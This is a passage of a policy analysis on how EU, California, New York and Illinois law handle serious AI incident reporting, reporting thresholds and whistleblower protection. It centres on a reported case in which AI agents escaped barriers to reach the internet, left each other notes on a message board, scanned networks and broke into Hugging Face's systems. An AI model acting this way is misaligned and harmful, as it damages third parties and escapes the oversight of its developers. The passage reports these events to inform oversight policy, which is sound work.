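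The lawyers' main objection is that the Act exempts research. The Next Web points out that the Act's reporting duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. If the duty covers only models on the market, a developer could have a serious accident with its most capable model before releasing it and not have to report the accident to the AI Office.

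This objection may not apply to every model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the duty to report might apply to that model if OpenAI was already selling it in July. At Anthropic, an unreleased research model caused only one of the three break-ins. The exemption could still cover the tests of the other two Claude models if those tests took place before the models were released.

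The wording of the exemption is also open to interpretation. It covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test on another company's servers meets that description. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that this one was unplanned.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could win its case on that ground without settling whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The intrusion happened about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, though the duties had already applied for almost a year.

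Even for a model on the market, it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role, the five days would have ended on 25 July. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some leeway.

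The code helps more with near misses by requiring companies to keep evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies should track and document possible signs of a serious incident before one happens, because such information is scattered and easily lost. A developer that followed this advice would have kept a record of the message board in May, but would not necessarily have had to send it to anyone.

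### Where to set the threshold

A threshold based on actual harm works badly for learning, because companies only have to report after an accident has happened. Applied to reactors, California's threshold would have excluded the rod tests at Ignalina, which harmed nobody, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which did not damage the fuel, even though other operators had the most to learn from those events.

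New York's original definition was much broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". It also covered critical failures of technical controls, according to National Law Review. Both descriptions fit what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, though the company could have disputed whether the events suggested critical harm.

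But AI agents fairly often act in ways nobody requested. The tens of thousands of incidents that companies and researchers were reviewing in September would have overwhelmed a small state office. In an example with invented numbers, developers have 20,000 incidents a year, 100 of which are serious precursors, and the office has time to read 1,000 reports properly.

| What developers must report | Reports per year | Serious precursors among them | Serious precursors the office finds |
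|---|---|---|---|
| Only serious harm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any failed barrier | 900 | 80 | 80 |
| Every incident, read at random | 20,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Every incident, sorted by software first | 20,000 | 100 | 48 |

When companies must report everything, the office receives a report of every serious precursor but reads only one in 20. In the last row, software makes a serious precursor ten times as likely to be read as an ordinary incident, which raises the number found from 5 to 48. Better software could make a low threshold practical. In this example, though, the office would still do better if companies reported only failed barriers, even though it would never hear of 20 serious precursors.

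A barrier could count as failed if an agent reached a system its developer had tried to keep it out of, or interfered with the monitoring of its actions. Staff can usually tell from the logs whether this happened, without estimating how many people a future model might kill. The rule would have covered the agents' internet access in May, the network scan in June and the break-in in July. American nuclear operators already report failed safety equipment in this way, and the NRC receives few enough reports to screen them all.

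Companies could report lesser incidents as totals, along with the number of runs they had checked. California already receives summaries from large developers every three months, and these could include the totals. If one company's agents suddenly began to probe their sandboxes ten times as often, the state could ask why without reading thousands of separate reports.

### The arguments over reform

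OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

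OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, and the word "could" might extend the definition to failed attempts. But the network scan of 27 June took place on OpenAI's own systems, so the company might not have had to report it. The Australian health portal held only aggregate data, which may not count as confidential. An attempt to insert malicious code into a public project, like the one in the British government's tests, might also fall outside the definition. The proposal would therefore cover another intrusion like July's more reliably than the warning signs that preceded it.

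Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener believes Newsom should have chosen SB 1047 over SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

That advocacy group mainly criticizes California for having no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Officials have to rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and the public learned of it from the company in August. A lower threshold would not help much if officials could not tell when a company had ignored it.

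Illinois's audits should help with this from 2028. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer may still make the auditor read documents on site or forbid copies, and it may redact the public version. Unlike METR, which needed OpenAI's invitation, the auditor has a legal right of access. But a yearly audit would mainly find warnings mishandled months earlier.

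Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Other developers would get the details that OpenAI left out of its report, but so would attackers. Requiring companies to send the full records to other developers and publish an edited version would keep most of the benefit.

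In November the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. They support the law's approach of letting companies design their own safety measures while public bodies check their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" and want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think that how incident reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, but some now have employers with a stake in it.

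The industry's case for a narrow threshold rests mostly on the Frontier Model Forum's warnings in May about volume and candour. Companies can also argue that a short deadline produces poor reports, because they know little in the first three days. New York's 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over the state's law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

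The argument about volume is convincing against a duty to report every anomaly, but much weaker against a duty to report failed barriers. The argument about deadlines is fairly easy to answer because all three states let a company amend its first report. Candour is harder to protect. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general, who sues developers under the law, can read them. An AI company's lawyers will therefore review every report carefully. Pilots were similarly wary of reporting to the FAA.

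### When a company stays silent

If managers decide not to report an incident, the authorities may learn of it only if an employee tells them. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also bans contracts that would prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the company loses, the court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

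SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's on-call responders would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the message board while working on something else might not. Contractors lost their protection when legislators amended the bill, so SB 53 would not protect Irregular's staff if they reported a fault they had noticed in a developer's tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the late amendments weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. Employees outside the protected group can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53.

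SB 53 also limits whom an employee can tell. It protects disclosures made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who is in the protected group and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, other developers or outside researchers such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers over what they had shared with outside experts, these rules would probably not protect them.

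The high threshold for catastrophic risk is also a problem here. In May, an employee who had seen agents leave each other notes would have struggled to show a specific danger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It might have been easier to argue that OpenAI was not following its own published safety framework, which violates SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. But the employee would have needed to know the framework well and be fairly confident about what it required.

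Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. That may be fast enough for a slow problem such as poor staffing. But if an employee had raised a concern on the day staff noticed OpenAI's message board, the company could have met every deadline in the law and still told its directors only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

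Whistleblower protection elsewhere is uneven. The original version of New York's law protected employees from retaliation, according to National Law Review, but the amended act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, a year before the audits, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Until then, employees there who want to report a danger have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
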